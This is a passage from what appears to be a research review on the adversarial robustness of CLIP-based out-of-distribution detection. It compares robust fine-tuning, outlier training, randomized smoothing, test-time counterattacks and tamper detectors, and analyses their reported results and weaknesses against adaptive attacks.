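TGA-ZSR, which trains the encoder to attend to the right parts of a perturbed image, appeared to be the second-best defence under PGD but had almost no accuracy left under AutoAttack. Testing detection with PGD alone could overstate robustness in the same way. AdvFLYP retains accuracy under both attacks at a perturbation size of 1/255, but at 4/255 even the version with penalties averages only 5.9% accuracy.

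Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, found that the perturbed images used for training can match a short caption less well without matching longer descriptions of the class less well. They perturbed images of six animal classes to lower their cosine similarity to "A photo of a" plus the class name. Every image then matched that caption less well, but only 64.8% matched longer descriptions less well, and only 28.6% did when the comparison also used separate patches of the image. Their method, SAFT, has a language model write several descriptions of each class, filters out the inaccurate ones and perturbs each image to lower its average similarity to the rest. Training on these images improved accuracy under attack by at least 3.85% on average over earlier methods, across 15 datasets.

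Rewording the prompts alone seems unlikely to protect a detector. Xu and colleagues found that paraphrasing class names barely weakened an attack that pulls images towards a class, so rewording may help only against attacks that push an image away from one sentence.

In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) used adversarial training throughout the image encoder's pretraining. They trained their model, ΔCLIP, on DataComp-1B, a web collection of about a billion image–text pairs. To save computation, they began with small images and two PGD steps, and ended with 336 × 336 images and four steps. They took the text encoder from ordinary pretraining and kept it frozen.

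Under attack at 4/255, ΔCLIP kept 60.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 42.5% for the best TeCoA encoder and 35.4% for the best FARE encoder. Its clean accuracy was 74.8%, close to the 76.6% that OpenAI's ViT-L/14 achieved at the same resolution. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects from unusual angles, ΔCLIP kept 42.9% accuracy under attack, compared with 13.1% for the best fine-tuned encoder.

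These are the strongest results for any CLIP-style encoder described here, and they suggest that broad pretraining protects an encoder when that pretraining is adversarial. They don't show how much each factor contributes, because ΔCLIP is a ViT-H/14, while the models it is compared with are ViT-L/14s, and it was also trained on far more perturbed images. Its higher resolution should make it easier to attack, since the attacker can change 2.25 times as many pixel values.

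Robust training may harm CLIP's performance on clean images more than standard tests show. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested vision-language models on difficult natural images in classification, segmentation and question answering, and found that robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases. Tu and colleagues found a link between accuracy and OOD detection, which suggests that OOD detection on clean images would get worse too. This is a guess, because they found the link unclear for models fine-tuned on ImageNet.

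### What the objectives imply for a detection score

The fraction inside the logarithm of TeCoA's loss is the softmax value of the correct class. MCM is the largest softmax value, so it can't be lower. If the true worst-case loss for a beagle photograph is ℓ, and MCM uses the same class list and temperature, no perturbation within the budget can push the photograph's MCM score below exp(−ℓ), which would protect against false rejection.

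TeCoA gives no matching protection against false acceptance, because it never trains on images that belong to none of the listed classes. ImageNet includes trucks, and TeCoA trains their images to stay closer to their own class names than to "beagle". But a pet recogniser that uses MCM has no truck names on its list, and the loss doesn't limit how far a truck photograph's score for "beagle" can exceed its scores for the other breeds. A detection score that also uses names from outside the list would do better. If "truck" is one of those names and the worst-case loss for the photograph is ℓ, the total probability assigned to the breeds is at most 1 − exp(−ℓ).

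FARE's objective works in both directions because it ignores classes. Let r be the largest distance between φ(x + δ) and φ₀(x) over all perturbations within the budget, and let L be the length of φ₀(x). If r is smaller than L, the embedding can rotate by at most arcsin(r/L). For small r/L, this moves the unit-length embedding by about r/L. Putting this into the earlier bound on MCM gives, approximately,

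|MCM(x + δ) − MCM₀(x)| ≤ r / (2τL)

where MCM₀ is the original model's score for the clean image. Schlarmann and colleagues prove a similar but looser result for clean images, that fine-tuning changes any cosine by at most 2r/L. They use it to argue that FARE preserves zero-shot accuracy. The same algebra covers perturbed images.

For the truck to reach the beagle's highest cosine of 0.30, its embedding has to rotate by just under five degrees. An attack cannot rotate it that far if r/L is below 0.083. For MCM at temperature 1, the two scores are 0.018 apart, and the general bound rules out a successful attack only if r/L is below 0.036. At temperature 0.01, r/L has to be below 0.004.

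### Why a low training loss is not a guarantee

The bound depends on r for the particular image under attack, but training provides only an average over other images. Suppose the average of (r/L)² over the training set is 0.001. If r/L were the same for every image, it would be about 0.032, below the safe limit of 0.083, and the truck would be safe from the attack on its highest cosine. But the average is also 0.001 if the embeddings of 99% of the images don't move at all and those of the other 1% can rotate by 18 degrees. An average of 0.001 allows up to one image in seven to exceed the safe limit, and an attacker can search for those images.

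The average may also be too low, because PGD can miss the worst perturbation. The training images come from ImageNet, while the OOD images in a real task can come from anywhere. Training with FARE at 2/255 reduced CLIP's clean accuracy on EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs, from 62.6% to 25.4%, so the encoder had clearly moved those embeddings even without an attack.

A guarantee would need a proven upper limit on r for each image. FARE gives good reason to expect smaller movements on average, which is worth testing with MCM, but it does not prove a limit for any given image.

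### Robust classifiers can still be weak detectors

The closest evidence comes from detectors that don't compare images with text. Mirzaei and Mathis took a classifier adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 and used three standard scores to detect CIFAR-100 images. The attacker perturbed images from both datasets at 8/255.

| Score | Clean AUROC | AUROC under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 79.3% | 16.0% |
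| Mahalanobis distance | 81.4% | 25.6% |
| OpenMax (recalibrated class probabilities) | 82.4% | 27.8% |

An ordinary classifier fell to between 0% and 4.3% on the same test, so adversarial training helped, but all three detectors still did much worse than chance. The result looks especially bad because both groups were attacked. Under the Gaussian model, if both groups contributed equally to the shift, attacking only one would leave the softmax score at about 46% and OpenMax at about 57%, which is still close to chance.

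The likely reason, which also applies to TeCoA, is that training on perturbed images of known classes teaches the network to separate those classes but includes no perturbed images from unknown classes.

### Adding outsiders to the training

*RODEO* generates the outlier images missing from the training data. It looks up words close in meaning to each class name, such as "nail" for "screw", and adds phrases for damaged versions, such as "broken screw". A diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step, starts from a partly noised training image, and CLIP steers it towards one of these words or phrases. A filter removes results that still match the original class. *RODEO* then adversarially trains an ordinary classifier on the known classes plus one extra class for the generated outliers, and uses the probability of that extra class as the outlier score.

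With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and nine OOD datasets, *RODEO* had an average AUROC of 93.2% on clean images and 69.5% when both ID and OOD images were attacked with a perturbation size of 8/255. Adversarial training without outliers scored 80.5% on clean images and 18.9% under attack. PLP, a detector with a CLIP backbone, scored 98.4% and 0.1%.

Training on outliers helps most when they resemble the known classes. Suppose known images score around 0 and test outliers around 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the training outliers score around 4, the best boundary between them and the known images is at 2, and half the test outliers are mistaken for known images even without an attack. If the training outliers score around 2, the boundary moves to 1 and only 16% are mistaken. *RODEO* compared several kinds of training outliers by AUROC under attack. On a CIFAR-10 task, noise images gave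 15.2%, ImageNet photographs 69.3%, and images generated with CLIP's guidance 70.2%, so the guidance added little there. It mattered far more on head scans, where ImageNet photographs gave 1.3% and generated images 68.6%.

AROS, the method of Mirzaei and Mathis, adversarially trains a classifier, fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and samples unlikely points as fake out-of-distribution features. It then trains a neural differential equation, a layer that moves each feature vector along a path until it settles. The training loss encourages in-distribution and fake out-of-distribution features to settle at different stable points, so that a slightly displaced vector returns to its stable point. A final layer separates the two groups.

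The table compares AROS with *RODEO* in Mirzaei and Mathis's tests. The ImageNet rows are averages over five OOD collections.

| Detector | ID data / OOD data | Budget | Clean | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RODEO* | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.6% | 37.8% |
| AROS | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 88.2% | 80.1% |
| *RODEO* | ImageNet / five collections | 4/255 | 71.3% | 17.3% |
| AROS | ImageNet / five collections | 4/255 | 79.8% | 70.6% |

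The average reported in *RODEO* is much higher than its result here because that average includes easy OOD sets such as handwritten digits. AROS's figures are remarkable, but its stability theorem doesn't certify them. Under the theorem, small enough displacements of a feature vector decay to zero, but it gives no bound on their size, and a vector pushed far enough will settle at the wrong point.

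One of the paper's control experiments also calls for caution, because AROS still reached 56.7% under attack on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 with an ordinary backbone in place of the adversarially trained one. An attack at 8/255 can usually change an ordinary network's features a lot, and the later layers receive only those features, so the differential equation may be hiding useful gradients from the attacker. However, the full system kept 78.9% under AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free search. An attack that moves an out-of-distribution image's backbone features directly onto those of an in-distribution image would be a sharper test.

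Neither RODEO nor AROS is zero-shot, because both train on images from the task and must be retrained whenever the class list changes. RODEO uses CLIP only to make training images, and AROS doesn't use text at all.

### A robust encoder with no training on the task

The nearest-neighbour detector of Mirzaei and colleagues is closer to how people use CLIP. Its adversarially pretrained ResNet-18 stays unchanged, and the operator only supplies a bank of normal images. The method needs no class labels, but it does need images, whereas MCM needs only class names.

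The table gives its AUROC at 4/255, with both groups attacked by 100 steps of PGD. The last column converts the loss into standard deviations under the Gaussian model.

| ID data / OOD data | Clean | Attacked | Combined shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / MNIST | 99.4% | 95.2% | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 / Fashion-MNIST | 98.2% | 89.4% | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 84.3% | 48.8% | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 76.6% | 40.2% | 1.4 |
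| CIFAR-100 / Fashion-MNIST | 97.3% | 85.8% | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-100 / MNIST | 87.0% | 61.7% | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 70.0% | 32.7% | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 64.6% | 26.8% | 1.4 |

AUROC under attack ranges from 27% to 95%, but the attack shifts the scores by nearly the same amount in every row. The robust encoder seems to limit how far an attacker can move the scores, so whether detection still works depends on the gap between in-distribution and OOD scores before the attack. By comparison, Fort's attack moved ordinary CLIP's scores by at least 4.1 standard deviations with a quarter of the perturbation budget, while perturbing only the OOD images.

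If a robust CLIP encoder limited the shift to 1.5 standard deviations and left clean scores unchanged, MCM's AUROC would fall from 99.6% to about 95% on pet breeds against unrelated photographs. It would fall from 90.8% to about 61% on the standard ImageNet test, and from 60% to about 21% on near-OOD images. These figures are illustrative, because the 1.5 value comes from a different network with a different score. Robust training would probably also narrow the gap between CLIP's in-distribution and OOD scores on clean images, which would lower all three results further.

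## Can an unmodified model be protected when it is used?

Adversarial fine-tuning changes CLIP's weights, but users may be unable to retrain the model or unwilling to lose accuracy on ordinary images. A defence can instead leave the weights unchanged and act on each input image. It can compute the out-of-distribution score from several noisy copies of the image, try to undo the attacker's change, or reject images that show signs of tampering.

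Nobody appears to have tested any of these defences on a zero-shot OOD score such as MCM or NegLabel. The results for smoothing cover detection scores, but those scores come from classifiers trained on the task. The results for correction cover CLIP, but only its class predictions, and the results for tamper detectors cover only attacks meant to produce a wrong label.

### Taking the median over noisy copies

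An attack tunes the pixels of one image, so adding random noise before computing the detection score may disrupt it. ROSS (Stoica et al.) adds Gaussian noise to the image 25 times, computes an ordinary detection score for each copy and takes the median. To get an out-of-distribution image accepted, the attacker has to push at least 13 of the 25 scores over the threshold without knowing which noise the detector will draw.

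ROSS also rewards stability, on the hypothesis that noise changes the scores of ID images less than those of OOD images. Let m be the median score, D the median distance of the 25 scores from m, and t the value that 95% of held-out ID images exceed. Then

ROSS(x) = min(m, t) + max(0, m − t) · (1 + λ/D)

with λ usually set to 0.05. The bonus applies only above t because some far-OOD images have scores that are low but very stable.

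The bonus can't change which images the detector accepts at the threshold t, because an image whose median is below t keeps that median as its score and an image above t stays above it. Only the order among accepted images changes, which affects AUROC. Yet on clean CIFAR-10 tests, Stoica and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 45.8% for ROSS and 53.8% for the median alone, which should be nearly equal under the usual definition. They may have treated OOD images as the positive class, as *TriScore* does, or t may not match the test images exactly.

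The table shows AUROC under a 40-step PGD attack at 8/255, averaged over six OOD datasets. The fDBD score measures how far an image lies from the classifier's decision boundaries.

| ID data | Score | ID images attacked | OOD images attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Highest softmax probability | 27.9% | 3.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | The same with ROSS | 52.3% | 52.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | fDBD | 35.5% | 17.9% |
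| CIFAR-10 | The same with ROSS | 59.1% | 58.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Highest softmax probability | 18.5% | 5.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | The same with ROSS | 38.0% | 37.5% |

On CIFAR-10, ROSS moves the detector's ranking from almost completely reversed to close to chance. This is a large improvement, but the detector still isn't usable, because FPR95 for the softmax score is 89.8% when the attacker raises the OOD scores. On CIFAR-100, the detector stays below chance.

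ROSS does about equally well against both directions of attack, unlike older perturbation-based detectors. Before scoring an image, ODIN perturbs it to raise its score, while PRO perturbs it to lower its score. On CIFAR-100 at 4/255, ODIN reached 31.4% with OOD images attacked and 27.8% with ID images attacked (the paper's running text swaps the two). PRO applied to fDBD showed the opposite pattern, with 28.4% when OOD images were attacked and 38.8% when ID images were. With OOD images attacked, fDBD alone did slightly better than with PRO, at 30.4%.

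How much performance the defence loses depends on the amount of noise. Stoica and colleagues varied the noise on CIFAR-10 with GEN, a confidence score based on entropy. The last column gives the loss in standard deviations, calculated with the Gaussian model used earlier.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Clean AUROC | OOD images attacked, 8/255 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 18.9% | 3.2 |
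| 0.05 | 89.6% | 43.9% | 2.0 |
| 0.1 (default) | 84.7% | 54.3% | 1.3 |
| 0.25 | 58.8% | 50.5% | 0.3 |

More noise limits how far the attacker can move the scores, but it also narrows the gap between clean ID and OOD scores. At the highest noise setting, that gap nearly disappears even without an attack.

These attacks followed the gradient of the underlying score without accounting for the noise. Stoica and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack on ROSS itself that averages gradients over random noise, using five copies per image at 4/255. It was weaker than the ordinary attack, leaving AUROC about three points higher. They say this is because averaged gradients are noisy estimates, while the plain gradient is exact. However, both attacks are allowed the same perturbations, so the best adaptive attack can't be weaker than the ordinary one. This search therefore failed to find better perturbations,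 and the figures in the tables are upper limits on ROSS's robustness. Black-box attacks failed to degrade ROSS reliably within 8/255, though the paper gives no figures for them.

All the networks were ResNets, and the attacks covered only the two CIFAR tasks. The stability hypothesis also looks doubtful for larger tasks. Used alone with GEN, stability had an average AUROC of 70% on CIFAR-10 but only 34% on CIFAR-100 and 38% on ImageNet, so on the latter two, ID images tended to have less stable scores than OOD images. On ImageNet, ROSS and the plain median had nearly the same clean AUROC (84.21% and 84.18%). The median seems to be the part of ROSS worth testing first on CLIP.

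### What smoothing can prove

Stoica and colleagues measure robustness and don't guarantee it. An earlier line of work used the same kind of noise to prove limits on what an attacker can do. Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, replace a classifier by its average over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If p is the smoothed classifier's highest class probability for an image, and p is above ½, then no perturbation with an L2 norm below σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can raise that probability above

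p + √(2/π) · Φ⁻¹(p)

The theorem puts an upper bound on the smoothed classifier's confidence, which limits how strongly an attacked OOD image can resemble a known class. The bound doesn't cover the original classifier. In practice, the operator also has to estimate p from thousands of noisy copies of each image (Franco and colleagues used 10,000), so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

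The ceiling is informative only for a narrow range of p. With σ = 0.12 and p = 0.6, it is 0.80 within a radius of 0.03. Changing every value of a 32 × 32 colour image by 1/255 gives an L2 norm of 0.22, about seven times that radius. Once p exceeds 0.66, the ceiling is above 1 and provides no useful limit. The theorem doesn't apply when p is below ½, though a good detector should give most OOD images low confidence.

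Franco and colleagues assigned a score of 0 to every image without a certificate when they computed their "guaranteed" AUROC. An OOD image with p below ½ therefore counts as safely rejected, even though no certificate rules out a small change that raises its score. The earlier detector ATOM scored 97% on this measure for CIFAR-10 and 45% under an actual attack with a budget of 0.01 (about 2.6/255). The two figures are compatible because they cover perturbations of different sizes, but the first is weak evidence of how ATOM would perform under the attack.

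The inequality behind the theorem applies to any score between 0 and 1. Gaussian smoothing limits the score's slope to √(2/π)/σ, so a perturbation of L2 norm r can raise the smoothed score by at most √(2/π) · r/σ. This holds for every image, including those with low confidence, and it would hold for MCM or NegLabel with no change to CLIP. But the limit is hard to use on images with many pixels. A change of 1/255 to every value of a 224 × 224 image has an L2 norm of 1.5, so the limit drops below 1 only if σ exceeds 1.2, which is more than the full range of a pixel value. A sharper constant would halve the required σ, but the noise would still make the photograph unrecognisable.

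Franco and colleagues also built a practical detector, DISTRO, which adds noise to the image and removes it with one step of a diffusion model before classification. DISTRO includes a separately trained discriminator, so it isn't purely an add-on, but ProoD is the same system without the denoiser, and comparing the two shows the denoiser's effect. At a budget of 0.01, adding the denoiser raised AUROC on attacked OOD images from 64% to 83% for CIFAR-10 and from 44% to 63% for CIFAR-100, with almost no change on clean images. They note that the diffusion step makes gradient estimates noisier and standard attacks less effective. Some of the gain may therefore come from a weaker search for attacks, as with ROSS.

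### Attacking the attacked image

*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* defends against PGD attacks by using PGD itself. The defense builds on how CLIP embeds images that PGD has perturbed to change their predicted class. Weak random noise moves the embeddings of these images less than those of clean images, while stronger noise moves them disproportionately far. The paper calls this false stability and attributes it to the attack having already followed the directions to which the encoder is most sensitive.

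The defence, test-time counterattacks, first adds random noise of up to 4/255 to the image and measures how far the embedding moves relative to the embedding's length. If the ratio is 0.2 or more, the method treats the image as normal and stops. Otherwise it runs a few steps of PGD to push the embedding as far as possible from where it started, again within 4/255. This is nearly the objective of Away From Start, the attack of Inkawhich and colleagues described earlier. An attacked image's embedding is presumably in the wrong place, so moving it away tends to help, even without knowing the right class.

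The table gives CLIP's average classification accuracy over 16 datasets, under ten-step PGD.

| Attack budget | No defence | Random noise only | Counterattack | Counterattack, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 2.7% | 3.9% | 39.2% | 59.8% |
| 4/255 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 20.6% | 56.0% |

Undefended accuracy on clean images is 61.5%, so the average loss is modest, but it is larger on some datasets. On ImageNet, clean accuracy falls from 59.7% to 49.4% with the two counterattack steps used at 1/255, and to 34.0% with the five steps used at 4/255. The operator has to choose the number of steps without knowing how strong the attack is. The benefit also depends on the encoder. In tests by Liu and colleagues against 100-step PGD at 4/255, the method kept 27.2% accuracy with ViT-B/32 but only 12.5% with ViT-B/16.

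All these attackers knew CLIP's weights but not that a counterattack would follow. The paper describes an adaptive attack that includes one approximate counterattack step in the attacker's objective, so that the image is still misclassified after the defence changes it. The paper gives no results for this attack but concedes that it may break the defence. It might be easier for an attacker to add a term to the objective that keeps the image from looking falsely stable. The defence would then stop after adding its random noise, which gives almost no protection by itself.

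In OOD detection, a counterattack wrongly applied to a clean beagle image would probably also get the image rejected, because Away From Start lowers MCM scores. False stability could also affect ROSS. If an attacked truck image has an unusually stable embedding under weak noise, a bonus for stability would reward the attack. ROSS's default noise may be strong enough to have the opposite effect (0.1 is about 25/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1), but no one has measured this for CLIP.

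### Why accuracy can be higher under attack

Liu and colleagues proposed a defence that was, surprisingly, more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. On ten fine-grained datasets with ViT-B/16, it correctly classified 93.8% of images attacked at 4/255 and 67.8% of clean images.

The method makes 31 altered versions of each image by cropping, compression, blurring, added noise and coarser colours. It keeps the 16 that CLIP classifies most confidently and computes the average displacement from the original embedding to theirs. The displacements scatter for a clean image, but most point the same way for an attacked one because each alteration partly undoes the attack. If the displacements' average cosine with the mean direction exceeds 0.8, the defence treats the image as attacked and moves its embedding along that direction by 2.5 times the average displacement. Otherwise it uses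 the average of the altered versions.

The estimated direction is close to the true direction from the attacked embedding to the clean one, with a cosine of about 0.95. But much of the defence's accuracy comes from moving the embedding beyond the average altered version. Averaged over 15 datasets and three attack settings, accuracy was 34.8% with a factor of 1 and 92.1% with a factor of 2.5.

An untargeted PGD attack uses the true label to push an image away from its class, so reversing the perturbation reveals the correct class even when CLIP misclassified the clean image. Among images that CLIP had got wrong before the attack, the defence classified between 85% and 96% correctly afterwards, depending on the dataset. When Liu and colleagues ran PGD with CLIP's own predictions as the labels, the defence's accuracy under attack no longer exceeded ordinary CLIP's accuracy on clean images (66.8%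 against 67.5% on six datasets).

Accuracy figures higher than clean accuracy therefore measure information that the attacker left in the image, and shouldn't be read as robustness. The 66.8% is a fairer number and still far above the 2.9% of undefended CLIP, but it depends on the attack leaving a usable trace. Liu and colleagues tested this with an adaptive attack that optimised through the whole defence and averaged over its random steps. On Caltech101 at 4/255, accuracy fell from 99.4% under the ordinary attack to 1.3% under the adaptive one. The perturbations were specific to the defence, since undefended CLIP classified 81% of the same images correctly.

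About 81% of these adaptive images still exceeded the 0.8 cut-off, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the attack remains detectable even where the correction fails. But their attack was optimized to change the class, not to lower the directional score, so the result doesn't show that an attack designed to avoid detection would also be caught.

The five datasets that Liu and colleagues label "ImageNet-OOD" are ImageNet and variants of it, such as sketches, with the same classes or a subset of them. They are used to measure classification accuracy, so they don't test rejection either.

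A version for detection scores would need changes. Keeping the most confidently classified copies makes sense when every image belongs to a listed class, but for a clean truck image shown to a pet recogniser, it would select the copies that look most like a particular breed and so tend to raise the score. For an attacked truck image, overshooting could leave the embedding further from "beagle" than it was before the attack. AUROC under attack might then exceed clean AUROC, for the same misleading reason.

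### Looking for signs of tampering

A detector of tampering doesn't try to recover the right score. It flags the image and leaves the next step to the operator.

*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* presents A4D, which detects attacks on other classifiers. A4D compares each image with ten fixed prompts, such as "An image with corrupted pixels". From 200 clean images, it learns the usual range of each of the ten similarities and their first principal component, the direction in which they vary most. An image's detection score is its position along that direction.

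Against a DeiT-Small classifier on Tiny-ImageNet, the AUROC for detecting attacked images was 98.2% for PGD and 98.4% for AutoAttack at 8/255, but 77.3% for the Carlini–Wagner attack, whose changes tend to follow the edges in the picture. The Carlini–Wagner figure was 62.8% when the target was ConvNeXt-Tiny. Detection also depends a good deal on the wording of the prompts, and "A noisy image" hardly separated clean from attacked images. The researchers chose the prompts by their performance on a validation set, so the method is not strictly zero-shot, despite its name.

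The paper's attacks mislead the classifier and take no account of A4D. Its scoring rule gives such an attacker an easy target. If z is the image embedding scaled to length 1, each similarity is a dot product of z with a fixed text embedding. Standardising the ten similarities and projecting them onto one direction therefore gives

A4D(x) = w · z − c

for a fixed vector w and constant c. The whole detector reads a single direction in a space of 512 or more dimensions. Someone attacking an MCM detector that A4D guards would have to raise z's similarity to "beagle" while keeping w · z in its normal range. That is one extra linear condition. It may cost some perturbation budget, but nothing in the formula suggests that it would cost much.

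*VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) aims to reduce false alarms, which can make an attack detector impractical. The method reads features from three depths of CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder during the pass that classifies the image. Three small trained models score the features, and a separate linear classifier must confirm every alarm. On ImageNet at 3/255, VoteAlign caught 99.97% of successful PGD attacks and raised 27 false alarms on 100,000 normal images. The best competing method caught 95.56% and raised 89 false alarms.

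Even 27 may be a lot where attacks are rare. If ten of 100,000 images were attacks, most alarms would still be false.

Wan and Yang set the alarm threshold so that, with a chosen probability, the false-alarm rate stays below a target. This guarantee holds only if normal images come from the same source as the calibration images, but a zero-shot system may receive photographs of anything. They also derive a guarantee for the detection rate, but it requires an independent sample of the attacks the system will face, which doesn't exist if the attacker changes method after studying the detector.

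The attackers in the test have full access to the classifier but optimise only for a wrong class, and the detector is applied only afterwards. The detector was also trained on PGD images with the same 3/255 budget as the test. To reduce false alarms, it flags an image only when the average score and the linear classifier agree, so an attacker who did target it would need to get past only one of them.

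### When the attacker targets the detector too

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten of the published adversarial-image detectors they tested, mostly by adding the detector to the attacker's objective. The detectors relied on signs specific to particular attacks, and attacks with the new objective didn't produce those signs. A4D and VoteAlign rely on the same kind of evidence, so their high detection rates apply to attackers who don't know about them.

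One reply is that a defence can realistically be kept secret. Liu and colleagues argue that attackers will usually optimise against plain CLIP, because its weights are public while operators deploy their defences privately. This describes many attackers today. The argument weakens as a defence becomes popular, because an attacker can assume that a system uses the same published code as many others, just as they can easily guess its encoder.

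The other reply is that a detector can still be useful if it is beatable, as long as fooling both it and the model takes a larger perturbation than fooling the model alone. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector stayed well above chance against an attacker who took it into account. It is unclear whether it would do so against a stronger search, or when the attacker aims to raise an OOD score. Testing A4D and VoteAlign against attackers who take them into account would be more informative than further results on standard attacks.

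If a system rejects every input that its tamper detector flags, even a perfect detector would only stop attacks that make the system accept an out-of-distribution input, such as a perturbed truck classified as a pet. It would not stop attacks that aim for a rejection. An attacker who wants a car to disregard a stop sign could perturb the sign, and the system would reject it because the detector flagged it.
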